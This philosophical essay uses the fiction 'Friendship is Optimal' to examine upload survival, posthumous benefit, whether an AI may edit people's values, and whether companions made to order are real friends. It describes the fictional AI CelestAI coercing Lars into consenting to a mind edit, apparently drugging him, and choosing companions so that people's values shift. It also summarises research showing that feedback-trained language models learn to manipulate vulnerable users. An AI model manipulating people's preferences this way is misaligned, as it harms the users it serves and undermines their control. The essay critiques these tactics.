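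The person therefore survives in the story's afterlife if continuity of mind is enough and the maker runs only one copy. The upload is a replacement if survival requires a living brain, and probably also if it requires a soul, unless the soul can follow the scan. On Parfit's view, uploading is roughly as good as survival, even with two copies. None of these views is clearly right enough for a customer to rely on.

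### What a replacement leaves behind

Suppose Ada died during the scan. The upload's delight in her cello then does nothing for Ada, just as a stranger's wouldn't. But some of what Ada valued could still come true.

Ada's strongest value, with a weight of 0.4, was that her son do well, and he can do well whether or not she is there to see it. The upload can't fulfil her values about friends and the cello, because she wanted to have friends and play the cello herself. The upload can fulfil her value about the theorem if she wanted the world to have a proof, but not if she wanted to prove it herself. So if her son thrives and the upload proves the theorem, Ada's fulfilment is 0.7 on the first reading and 0.4 on the second, though the upload's own score may be perfect.

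These figures rest on the assumption that the dead can benefit at all. Heathwood's impression is that most people think they can't (*Posthumous Harm*, 2026). But Aristotle mentions a common belief that honours, dishonours and the fortunes of one's children can be good or bad for the dead, just as they can be for a living person who doesn't know about them.

### Who gets the benefit?

The main modern argument compares the dead with a living person who doesn't know what is happening. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, though he never finds out or suffers for it. If that is a misfortune for him, something can be bad for a person without affecting their experience. It then seems arbitrary to say that the same ridicule stops being bad for him once he has died.

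David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019) develops this argument, and his department's announcement, *David Boonin's Book "Dead Wrong"* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2019), sets out the steps. It starts from the claim that we can wrong and harm living people without affecting their conscious experience. If we can, then frustrating their desires is one way to do it, and if that is so, we can do it after they are dead. The book's thesis, quoted in *David Boonin* (Timmerman, 2022), covers acts that "make that person's life go less well for them", so it doesn't depend on whether "harm" is the right word for what happens to the dead.

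The obvious objection comes from Epicurus, who argued that while we exist, death has not come, and when it comes, we no longer exist. Nagel's man is alive while his friends laugh at him, but if Ada is dead when her son recovers, she no longer exists to benefit from his recovery.

George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg both answered in 1984 that the one who benefits is the person as they were when alive. Feinberg had earlier suggested that a dead person's interests could be harmed in their own right, but he dropped this idea because it treated each interest as a little person. On the 1984 view, Ada benefits during the years when she wanted her son to do well, and Dorsey would also say she benefits then.

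As with the man on Everest, this doesn't require the future to change the past. James Stacey Taylor, who doubts that anyone can harm the dead, accepts that later events can settle whether an earlier claim was true, but he wants a separate argument that they can also settle whether someone was harmed earlier. Heathwood thinks the argument is short: if having a frustrated desire is bad for you, and your desire is in fact frustrated, then you are worse off while you have it.

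Some philosophers place the benefit after death instead, or say that it happens at no time. If it comes after death, its recipient no longer exists. If it comes at no time, it is very unlike ordinary benefits such as the relief of a headache, which we can easily date. The Pitcher and Feinberg answer avoids both difficulties, but Joan Callahan objected that it makes a negligent undertaker guilty of harm years before he does anything negligent. Raymond Belliotti replied that the harm can fall earlier while the blame begins only when the undertaker acts, which seems right.

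### Why should it matter if nobody feels it?

Explaining when a supposed benefit occurs doesn't show that it is a benefit. Douglas Portmore argued in 2007 that no plausible version of the desire theory leaves room for posthumous harm. Part of his complaint is that nobody has explained how to exclude desires like Parfit's about the stranger on the train while counting desires about things like one's reputation after death. Heathwood mentions a possible answer, which is to count a desire if the person did something to bring about what they wanted. That would include the recovery of Ada's son but exclude the stranger's recovery.

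Brandt's roller coaster raises a further difficulty because the dead, like the man who no longer wants the ride he wanted at six, have lost interest in everything. Defenders of posthumous benefit can reply that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it when the day came, while wishes about one's funeral have no such condition. But Heathwood points out that a stubborn six-year-old might have wanted the ride no matter what, and it still seems no loss to the man if he misses it. It also doesn't quite help that the dead never changed their minds. If the man lost his desire through a blow to the head, he didn't change his mind either, and his family would still have no obligation to give him the ride.

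The man with the ticket is still alive and has other desires that the ride would frustrate, but if Ada died in the scan, she has no later desires. So if the upload stops caring about the son, what that means for Ada's good depends on whether the upload is Ada. If it is, her new values are a better guide to her good than her old ones. If it is somebody else, Ada never stopped loving the son, so the weight *w* on her prior values should be 1 when we ask what is good for her, and the upload's indifference is irrelevant.

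*Posthumous harm* (Luper, 2004) gives another reason to take posthumous events seriously, arguing that if nothing after our deaths can harm us, it's irrational to care how our reputations or projects fare afterwards. That seems too strong. Ada can sensibly want her son to be well after her death for his sake, whether or not it would also be good for her. Someone who leaves money to a hospital isn't making a mistake even if they gain nothing by it. Similarly, the maker may have a duty to keep a promise to a dead customer even if breaking it wouldn't make the customer's life any worse.

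That leaves the judgement about Nagel's man, and the similar one about two people who spend forty years growing marrows, where one person's marrows are real and the other's are illusory. If the betrayed man's life goes worse than he thinks, it's hard to see why events after his death couldn't also affect how well it went. A hedonist can reject both judgements, and so can anyone who, like Heathwood in his earlier work, counts a desire only if the person believes it is satisfied. For everyone else, a posthumous benefit is probably possible but small. Ada gets nothing from it that a reliable brother with some money couldn't have given her by looking after her son. The benefit comes from what the maker does outside the constructed world, and it would be just as large if the maker had never started the upload.

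### The person who wanted to survive

Many of CelestAI's early customers are dying, and they most want to go on living. Suppose one of them has three months left, and he gives survival a weight of 0.7 and his wife's security the other 0.3. If the upload is a replacement, at most 0.3 of what he values can be fulfilled, however happy the upload is. He also loses his last three months. David, who was young and healthy, might have lost fifty years.

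This loss doesn't depend on whether posthumous harm is possible. On the usual account, death is bad for someone when they would otherwise have had a better life, and even a hedonist can accept that. So if uploading replaces people, they suffer a fairly clear loss in return for a disputed benefit.

If the upload is not the man who died, nobody would notice the loss. The upload would remember being afraid, find himself well, and tell his wife that uploading had worked. He would say this whether or not the man had survived, so his testimony is not evidence either way, and neither is the same testimony from a million other uploads.

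The answer depends on what the dying man wanted. If he mainly wanted someone who remembered his marriage to go on loving his wife, a replacement can do that, and may comfort her more than a grave would. But if he wanted to be there himself, a replacement doesn't fulfil his desire, even if Parfit was right that he had no good reason to care about the difference.

| | What felt satisfaction in the constructed world gives the person who died | What fulfilment of prior values gives them |
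|---|---|---|
| The upload is the same person | All of it | Everything they valued that is really so |
| The upload is a replacement | Nothing, because the upload has it | Only values that don't require them to be there, and nothing if the dead can't benefit |
| The upload is a replacement, and they wanted above all to survive | Nothing, except the comfort of expecting it beforehand | At most their lesser values, because the main one has failed |

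A maker that doesn't know whether its customers survive can still take the uncertainty into account. Let *p* be the chance that the upload is Ada, and *q* the chance that the dead can benefit. Suppose that, if she survives, a pleasant year in Equestria and a good year for her son would be worth the same amount to her. The pleasant year is then worth *p* times that amount, and the son's good year is worth

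*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

times it. If both chances are one half, the pleasant year counts for 0.5 and the son's good year for 0.75. The less sure the maker is that people survive, the more it should do for what they cared about outside. CelestAI turns all of that into hardware.

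## May the maker change people's values so that they can be satisfied?

Helping Ada's son could take the maker years of work outside the constructed world. It would be much easier to stop Ada caring about him, because her love for him is a pattern in the maker's hardware, and the maker can change it about as easily as it changes the weather in her shard.

Let *v* stand for a person's values and *w* for the whole world, inside and outside the simulation. (In Ada's second calculation *w* was a weight, but here it isn't.) Then *S*(*v*, *w*), a number from 0 to 1, is how well that world satisfies those values. Someone who wants to help you normally takes *v* as given and tries to improve *w*. A maker that can edit minds chooses both, so it can leave the world alone and look for values that the world already meets. Take the Ada whose son is miserable, and let *v*′ be her values after the maker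 has deleted her concern for him and rescaled the rest:

*S*(*v*, *w*) = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6

*S*(*v*′, *w*) = 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.167 = 1.0

The world is the same in both lines, and Ada's son is miserable in it. Refusing to rescale doesn't help, because the maker can instead make her love the cello five times as much, which also gives a total of 1.0 (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5).

Nobody has deceived the edited Ada. She feels satisfied, believes that she has everything she values, really does have it, and knows that she does, so she is fully satisfied by all four measures. Requiring fulfilment gave the maker a reason not to forge her son's calls, but it doesn't protect against value editing. In the extreme case, a maker free to choose *v* wouldn't need to build Equestria. It could satisfy everyone by making them care only that seven is a prime number.

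An instruction to satisfy values therefore needs some limit on which values the maker may create. CelestAI's limit is the person's consent.

### Lars asks

According to the tropes page on *Friendship is Optimal*, Lars spends a miserable first month as the pony Hoppy Times. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered him to enjoy being a pony, and that he would have refused if he had known at the start. He complains about the month and asks why CelestAI didn't arrange for him to choose the change himself. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it did.

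The month of misery was a sensible choice for a machine with CelestAI's goal. Suppose the best life it could give Lars would score 0.90 a month if it left him unaltered and 0.91 if it altered him, and the month of misery scores zero. The plan that includes the misery catches up in month 91, after about seven and a half years, and is ahead from then on.

A person's consent is normally evidence about what is good for them. A surgeon learns something when a patient asks for an operation, because the patient might not have asked. But if CelestAI can get nearly anyone to agree to bad edits as well as good ones, Lars was about equally likely to agree whether or not the edit was good for him, so his agreement is almost no evidence that it was.

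Consent also gives people control, and CelestAI's rule preserves some of it. The rule stopped CelestAI from altering Lars on his first day, and someone stubborn enough might refuse indefinitely. But a landlord who turns off the heating until the tenant signs a new lease also gets a real signature from someone with a good reason to sign. The landlord created that reason by controlling the heating. Lars likewise had a good reason to ask for the edit, and CelestAI controlled everything that gave him that reason.

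### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that satisfying such preferences is a poor guide to how well off people are, because the preferences have adjusted to what people can get. Philosophers call these *adaptive preferences*. A ban on them seems to cover Lars, who hated being a pony, couldn't stop being one, and ended up liking it.

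Yet Elster's account seems to allow Lars's change. The fox changes its mind without noticing, as a way of easing its frustration. Elster contrasted this with *character planning*, in which people see what they can't have and deliberately try to like what they can. Lars did this with technical help. Elster also thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing options return, while preferences learned from experience tend to last. If CelestAI offered Hoppy Times his human body back, he would probably turn it down. His refusal would show only that CelestAI edits minds well, but by Elster's test his new preferences would look learned from experience.

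Serene Khader, who writes about women living in poverty or oppression, uses a different definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A preference is adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and is one we would expect to change in better conditions. For example, a woman may believe she should eat last and least, and give up the belief once there is plenty of food and her family treats her as an equal. Hoppy Times has company, perfect health and more than enough to eat. His life may be shallow, but it's hard to say that it falls below a basic level of flourishing. Khader's definition would count more clearly against a maker that left someone caring only about warm baths. But to apply it, the maker needs to know what flourishing is, and it had hoped to avoid needing to know that by asking people what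 they want.

Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences can be entirely rational and worth pursuing, and uses the person's own appraisal to tell the good ones from the bad. This seems right in ordinary life. A violinist who loses two fingers and comes to love conducting needn't be fooling herself. But CelestAI gave Hoppy Times his new preference by altering his mind, and he appraises the preference with that altered mind.

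These accounts work best when nobody controls what is out of reach, as in the fable, where the fox simply finds the grapes too high. But CelestAI put what Lars wanted out of his reach, knowing that he would give up, and gained from it when he did.

### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt pointed out in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it, so a cure would hardly violate his values. Lars could defend his edit the same way, because by the end of the month he wanted to be someone who enjoyed being a pony. CelestAI's requirement that people want the change deep down is close to this idea.

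It would stop the maker from deleting Ada's love for her son, since she wants to go on loving him. But Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire gains no special authority by being about another desire. And if the maker can edit these higher desires as well, they only make *v* longer. The maker can give Ada a wish to be free of her love and then grant it. A few years of painful phone calls might also produce that wish without any editing.

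People can also approve every step of a change that they would have rejected as a whole. Hoppy Times might ask CelestAI to stop him missing his money, then to stop parties boring him, then to stop him minding how little he does all day. The result would have horrified Lars, and perhaps also the Hoppy Times who made the first request.

### Asking a better-informed Lars

Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) offers a more demanding test, based on what a fully informed version of you would want the actual you to want. The test fits value editing unusually well, because the maker would ask whether a fully informed Lars would want the actual Lars to enjoy being a pony.

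David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) shows why there may be no answer. The informed Lars has to know from the inside what it is like to be a rich man who finds ponies ridiculous and what it is like to be a contented Hoppy Times. If he lives one life after the other, the first affects how he experiences the second, so his verdict may depend on the order, which the maker chooses. If he forgets each life before starting the next and then gets all the memories back at once, it's unclear what would make his reaction to that jumble the right one.

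Connie Rosati adds in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that the informed person may be so different from you that you have no reason to care what they recommend. How people respond to information also depends on their character, so I can't see a neutral version of Lars for the maker to ask. As long as Lars has contempt for ponies, he will find Hoppy Times's contentment contemptible, however vividly he knows it. Once he loses that contempt, he has already undergone the change he is supposed to judge.

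Eight years before the story, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) made a related proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* about what a machine as powerful as CelestAI should do. Iceman knew his work, and the post *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* traces the AI that misunderstood smiles to Yudkowsky's essays, the *Sequences*. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to humanity. It is what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The machine would act on these wishes where they agree strongly enough.

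Yudkowsky meant this as a goal for a machine serving everybody, not as a rule for altering one man, but parts of it apply well to Lars. He gives several explanations of why handing Fred box A doesn't help him. One is that Fred would have chosen B if he had known the facts. Another is that Fred will predictably regret choosing A and be satisfied with B. These explanations agree about the boxes but can differ about value editing, because a competent editor can make sure that nobody regrets an edit. The absence of regret therefore isn't evidence that the edit was good.

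Regret after a change can be useful evidence. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to murder Steve and tells himself it's for the good of others, but really he hates Steve. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and without the hatred he would be appalled at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore thinks killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. Fred already wanted to become the person who would feel this regret, whereas Lars didn't want to be a happy pony until CelestAI gave him a reason to.

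Yudkowsky also measures the *distance* of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The distance is short if the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. He thinks people helping a friend shouldn't go beyond a short distance, though he expects a machine to need different rules. The offer to Lars would have taken one sentence to explain on his first day, but he would have refused it.

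He also wants the machine to treat extrapolated objections differently from extrapolated requests. Our distant future selves should be able to call out "Wait! Stop! You're going to predictably regret that!" But if they turned out to love cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, that would be no reason to fill our lives with it now. I think this asymmetry is the most useful part of the proposal for value editing. An informed Lars could veto an edit by objecting, but his approval would not be enough to authorise it. The drawback is that the maker would sometimes leave a person unhappy when an edit would have helped.

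The condition about growing up together matters too. Yudkowsky says that the machine shouldn't extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions alone in a padded cell. Hoppy Times isn't alone, since his shard has a hundred mares in it, but CelestAI designed nearly everyone he talks to.

### Keeping score when the score can change

We could let prior values decide, without the idealised selves. This would protect Ada's love for her son, but it has problems that are clearest in work on ordinary AI systems. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should aim at if its actions can change the preferences it is meant to serve.

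Computer scientists often model a planning machine as a *Markov decision process*. The machine is in some situation *s*, takes an action *a*, arrives in a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward. It tries to get the largest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, *θ*, for everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both:

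(*s*, *θ*) → (*s*′, *θ*′), with reward *R*_*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

Here *θ* corresponds to *v*, and *s* corresponds to *w*. The same event can have a different reward under each *θ*, so somebody has to decide which *θ* to use. If no plan is best for every *θ* the person could reach, the case is *normatively ambiguous*.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the idea, so the first one scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one scores 100. If each step is scored by the values Bob holds at the time, the running total is −100, then 0, then 100, and any system planning three or more steps ahead will convert him. Lars's bad month has the same structure.

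They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which a person has two possible sets of values and the change from one to the other is permanent. Suppose that the average reward per step, over an endless future, is higher after the change than the best the system could do without it:

average after the change − best average without it > *ε*, for some *ε* above zero

If a person's values can be replaced with ones that are even slightly easier to satisfy, a system that scores each moment by the values the person holds at that moment will replace them, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is a serious problem for an immortal upload, because the small gains have unlimited time to outweigh any misery along the way.

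Making a system plan less far ahead can rule out slow manipulation, but it doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead may feed people clickbait, because it accounts for the immediate click but not for the disillusionment that longer planning would reveal.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each. The last column below applies the objectives to Lars, assuming that his starting values are the ones he arrives with and that the maker, like CelestAI, must wait for him to ask.

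| Objective | Which values count | Main fault | What happens to Lars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy | The maker arranges the bad month |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing | The maker arranges the month, however bad, if he ends up glad of it |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | It can lock people into old values | He stays as he is, unless his first values favour the edit |
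| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on improving on that course | It depends on whether he would have got used to being a pony |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course alone | It often allows only inaction | He gets no edit, and no new friend who might change his mind |
| Myopic reward | Current values, one step ahead | Quick manipulation can still pay, and the system is less capable | The maker doesn't plan the month, but may alter him if he asks |
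| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it | It depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | It often allows only inaction | He stays as he is, because the Lars who has just arrived objects |

Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. Such an objective is fine if we have the right values to put into it, but finding those values was the original problem.

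Initial reward is the same as approval by prior values alone, and its faults are less obvious. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, a system that optimizes initial reward will keep him believing, and will pull him back if he drifts away. It can also change the values it was meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if this makes him unhappy. An assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still counts only what he wanted at the start. In the example he loses 10 points at every step by his current values, and choosing other numbers could make the loss arbitrarily large.

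These examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each objective can go wrong but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have found a rule that works, but they are cautiously hopeful because people help each other acceptably without one.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the problem isn't only theoretical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025). The models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest. Because the users were simulated, we can't tell from the experiment whether a real person's values would have changed. But the results suggest that a system rewarded for approval may find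 the people whose approval is easiest to get.

### Teachers, therapists and friends

A complete ban on changing people's values would be absurd. Teachers, therapists and friends change them all the time, and we are often grateful. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason for building a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. They imagine a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained to serve Charlie's initial preferences would encourage those ways of thinking, even if Charlie was bound to question them later.

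They also note that an influence can look good even when its numbers match those in Bob's case. Suppose a boy hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. His scores could be the same as Bob's. So we can't use *S*(*v*, *w*) to distinguish a piano teacher from CelestAI, and we have to look at how the change comes about.

Teaching someone to value something depends partly on what there is to appreciate in it. A pupil whose teacher plays him Bach every day for a year may come to love the music because of what he hears in it, or may go on hating it. Value editing could make him love the sound of a dentist's drill just as well as Bach. If a method could have produced the opposite value just as easily, its success doesn't show that there is any reason to hold the new one. Indoctrination also does badly on this test, which is the right result.

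Medicine is a harder case because an antidepressant doesn't give anyone a reason to enjoy their friends, and it might work equally well for someone with dreadful friends. But a depressed woman who takes one usually wanted to enjoy her friends all along. The drug helps her do something she already valued, so she can approve of the change by the values she held before taking it.

I think people should therefore be free to come to value new things by encountering them, even if their earlier selves would not have agreed to the change. This avoids locking Charlie into his old habits. A direct edit should be allowed only if it is acceptable by the person's existing values taken together, including the value it would remove. Deleting Ada's love for her son fails this test, because by her prior values it leaves her at 0.6 with her son still miserable.

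Lars's edit might pass. His complaint that his fortune was useless suggests that he cared most about enjoying himself. If he did, and if his contempt for ponies was mainly a matter of taste, he had a good reason to give it up. He may have refused on the first day because he misjudged how unhappy he would be.

CelestAI could have found out honestly whether Lars wanted to be changed by explaining the option when he arrived, making his unaltered life as good as it could, and waiting to see whether he asked. It could also have offered him a week's trial, changed him back, and let the old Lars decide while the week was fresh in his memory. At the end of the week he might have begged to stay as he was, like Parfit's Russian begging for his estates, so he would have had to agree in advance that CelestAI should ignore such a plea. A request made under these conditions would be real evidence, because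 he might not have made it.

A maker can also change people's values without editing their minds directly. Suppose CelestAI wants Light Sparks to care less about magic and more about parties. It can fill his shard with charming ponies who find magic dull. They have minds of their own and he really likes them, so his values seem to be changing in the ordinary way, through friendship. But CelestAI could just as easily have made ponies who found parties dull. Choosing his friends to change him is a slower way of editing his values, and he is much less likely to notice it.

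## Are companions made to satisfy you really friends?

The ponies who draw Light Sparks away from magic really like him, and they may not know that CelestAI chose them to do it. If he found out, though, he might wonder whether he had any friends. Ada's score depended on the same question.

### What friendship requires

Aristotle distinguished three kinds of friendship by what the friends value in each other. Some friends are useful to each other, like neighbours who lend tools. Others enjoy each other's company, like regular tennis partners. In the kind he thought best, each friend admires the other's character and wishes them well for their own sake.

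In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, Helton (2026) starts from a condition she says philosophers largely accept, that friends must care about each other for the other's sake and be disposed by that care to look after each other. She argues that neither today's chatbots nor their users can meet this condition. A chatbot doesn't care about its user because it has no feelings or deep values. The user may be devoted to the chatbot but can't look after it for its own sake because it has no interests of its own, just as servicing a car only serves its owner or the purpose someone built it for. Helton assumes without arguing that present systems lack feelings and interests, though few theorists would disagree.

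In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher lists four conditions often placed on what Aristotle considered the best kind of friendship. The friends must share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals, and spend time together in varied circumstances. It also seems reasonable to require that either friend be able to leave and that they have a history together.

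Few human friendships meet all of these conditions. Chappell, in *Three Friendships*, treats friendship as a role with its own duties, like being a parent or a lifeguard, and doubts that anyone will find one simple formula for it. Helen Ryland's *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* argues that friendship comes in degrees, and that people can in theory already be friends with a social robot to some degree. If so, the conditions measure the degree of friendship, though it's hard to see how a relationship without any care on one side could be more than a very slight friendship.

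| Condition | David and Butterscotch | David and CelestAI |
|---|---|---|
| Each cares about the other for the other's sake | Yes | Doubtful in both directions |
| Shared values and interests | Yes, by design | CelestAI takes an interest in whatever satisfies him |
| Honesty | Depends on what each knows about her origin | CelestAI seldom lies but often misleads |
| Equality | Similar minds, in a world arranged around him | None |
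| Varied time together | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to leave | Depends on how CelestAI made her | He can't leave CelestAI's world except by dying |
| Shared history | Partly invented | Real |

### Butterscotch

Most of the argument about artificial friends is about whether they have minds. Danaher (2019), in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, argues that we can plausibly consider robots to be friends of the best kind Aristotle described. One reason, he writes in an essay for IEET, is that we know our human friends' minds only through their behaviour, so a robot that behaved just as well would give us the same grounds for calling it a friend.

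But we want a friend to care about us, and their behaviour is only our evidence that they do. A man who learns that his wife has faked her affection for thirty years won't feel better because she faked it well. Danaher replies that people betray and manipulate each other too. This shows that befriending a robot may be no riskier than befriending a person, but it doesn't show that acting like a friend is enough to be one.

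This dispute applies to David's time in the game, because Butterscotch was then a puppet. In a thesis on what she calls "quasi-friendships" with robots, Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend from users who only imagine it as part of a game. She considers the first group deluded. Many players of *Equestria Online* didn't realise that a powerful AI was operating all the characters, so some of them may have been making an honest mistake. The dispute no longer applies to David once he uploads, because Butterscotch then has a mind. She can care about him, he can do her good, and they meet Helton's condition.

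Butterscotch loves David because CelestAI made her that way, but nobody chooses what they find lovable. A mother doesn't decide to love her baby, and her love isn't fake just because hormones helped cause it. Whether Butterscotch's love responds to what David is like matters more than where it came from.

CelestAI could have made her in two ways. It could predict that David will be gentle and studious, and create a mare who likes gentle, studious stallions. If he turned cruel, she would stop loving him. Or it could adjust her whenever her affection drops, so that she would love him whatever he did. As long as David stays gentle, he may never notice the difference. But her love depends on his character only in the first case, where CelestAI has acted like a good matchmaker.

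Chappell opens with a scene from *Shrek* in which Donkey tells Shrek that he is mean and never appreciates anything, then says that friends forgive each other. A companion who can't be offended never has anything to forgive. Butterscotch seems capable of taking offence, but many of the other ponies may not be. The TV Tropes page *Friendship is Optimal* says that uploaded people can have any pony in their shard, as a partner or as little more than a bed warmer, and that the ponies are happy with this. If the mares in Lars's shard would sleep with him however he behaved, they are hardly responding to him. They could still be Aristotle's second kind of friend, the kind based on pleasure, since everyone enjoys the party.

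Butterscotch's history with David is odder than her love for him. She presumably remembers meeting him when he was an unnamed unicorn, although she had no mind at the time. She may not remember his first kindness to her, because CelestAI has removed the bullying from her past. Only David's memories of those days come from experience. This should matter less as time passes, since after ten years they will have plenty of quarrels and jokes that they both experienced.

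Butterscotch may also not know that CelestAI made her to be David's companion. Characters in the game warned new players not to mention the human world to other characters. If the same custom holds in the shard, David knows why she was made and she doesn't, so he would be the one failing to be honest. The truth might hurt her, but it concerns her whole existence, and a friend who kept it from her after she had asked would be treating her much as CelestAI treats its customers.

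On a bleaker reading of the story, every pony is CelestAI in disguise. CelestAI could keep everybody company by itself and do it better than any pony. But most people would probably come to resent living beside someone better than them at everything, so it gives them companions who are their equals and lets them forget about CelestAI. A pony with her own mind isn't a disguise, even if CelestAI designed her. But she is close to being one if CelestAI steers what she thinks and says from moment to moment, and David couldn't detect that.

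A maker could at least avoid confusing people about its puppets. Elder (2016) advises against manufacturing "false friends" until robots are capable of real friendship. She approves of Paro, a robot seal, partly because people seldom meet seals and are unlikely to mistake it for a real one, whereas an elderly patient might mistake a realistic robot child for a real child. In a shard, the puppets could all wear a visible marker, such as the same hat. David would then know which ponies he could hurt and which would forget his secrets as soon as he told them.

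### CelestAI

CelestAI is nice to people because it needs their cooperation. When pressed, it insists that its friendship is purposeful but no less real. It has a point, because a purpose spoils a friendship only if there is nothing else to the friendship. People join choirs to make friends and get to know their colleagues to make work bearable, and some of these friendships outlast the choir or the job.

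CelestAI's purpose is to satisfy David's values, which is hard to separate from caring about him. It will never abandon him for somebody more useful. But wanting David's values satisfied isn't quite the same as caring about David. He might matter to it only as a source of satisfaction, as a field matters to a farmer who wants wheat.

The way CelestAI treats people who haven't yet agreed to upload supports the colder interpretation. Lars gets drunk on a single virtual beer at an Equestria Experience center, and *Friendship is Optimal* notes a suggestion that CelestAI injected alcohol into his blood to make him easier to persuade. Friends who thought Lars would be happier as a pony would tell him so, but very few would drug him.

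*Being friendly* is also different from being a friend. The staff at your favourite coffee shop are friendly, but you would be surprised if they took you aside to discuss your drinking. A friend might do that, even if it made you angry. By this standard, CelestAI is only friendly to Hoppy Times. He spends his afterlife getting drunk, and it doesn't object because it can't morally judge anyone. Drink can't damage his liver or lose him his job, but a friend could still ask whether he really wanted to spend the next thousand years this way.

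David would also have trouble being a friend to CelestAI. He can't comfort it, cook for it or lend it money, and the kindest thing he can do for it is to enjoy himself. Even this is kind only if CelestAI has interests of its own. It has a goal, but Hanna wrote it, and Helton might say it is more like a car's purpose than something that can go well or badly for CelestAI. The story doesn't settle whether CelestAI feels anything. If it doesn't, David can be fond of it but can't do anything for its sake.

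Aristotle thought that friends could be unequal, as parents and children are, but that a person and a god are too far apart to be friends. He even asked whether we can wish for our friends to become gods, since we would then lose them. The gap between David and CelestAI is at least that large. At best their relationship is Aristotle's first kind, in which each is useful to the other. If CelestAI is to satisfy David's values through friendship, that friendship has to come mostly from the ponies.

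### Is it wrong to make someone to suit someone else?

If Butterscotch is a real friend, her own life can also go well or badly. The Eldraeverse post *Friendship is Optimal* describes the uploaded humans as very lucky, but calls it "really horrifying" that a superintelligence makes minds like Butterscotch's as instruments for satisfying other minds, without first checking whether those other minds' values are sane or ethical.

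Someone should check what kinds of companions CelestAI creates. Some uploads go on fighting and killing whatever they meet because this satisfies their values. CelestAI could give them mindless puppets to fight, or it could give them ponies with minds who enjoy being stabbed and recover in hospital. The second option might produce a higher satisfaction score, because the ponies would be satisfied too. Most people would want a rule against creating such ponies, even though nobody in the shard would complain.

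David's values are harmless, so the objection to making Butterscotch has to be that she is an instrument at all. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), the philosopher Steve Petersen disagrees with this kind of objection. He argues that it could be permissible to create artificial people who want to do our chores, since they would spend their lives doing what they most wanted to do. Their desires would come from a designer, but ours come from genes and upbringing, which we didn't choose either. A servant can't complain that its designer should have given it a love of sailing instead, because that would have meant making somebody else.

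In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to the idea that artificial minds can't complain about how we treat them because they wouldn't exist without us. We wouldn't accept this argument from a couple who had a child only on condition that they could painlessly kill it later. The child's happy years wouldn't give them the right to do so. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that creating someone increases what you owe them, because you are responsible for what they are like and for much of what happens to them.

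*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) discusses conscious machines that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for trivial human benefits. Such a machine wants far too little for itself, even though it gets what it wants. The paper proposes that anyone who makes a being with the moral status of a human should design it to appreciate its own worth and leave it free to explore other values, including ones its designer wouldn't have picked.

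This is a good answer to Petersen's best point. Butterscotch's contentment, like Hoppy Times's, is weak evidence that CelestAI has treated her well. But Lars had earlier values that the edit went against, while the puppet Butterscotch had none, so CelestAI overrode nobody's wishes by making her as she is. It also couldn't have asked for her consent, just as parents can't ask for their children's before they exist. She can still reasonably want the chance to change later.

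Chappell points out that we can ask whether any given role should exist, and gives slavery as an example of one that shouldn't. Making friends to order may not always be wrong in the same way. Parents sometimes have a second child partly to give the first company, and hardly anyone condemns them as long as they love the second child just as much and let her have her own friends and eventually leave home. But raising her to want only to amuse her brother would be monstrous, and it would be worse if she were happy about it.

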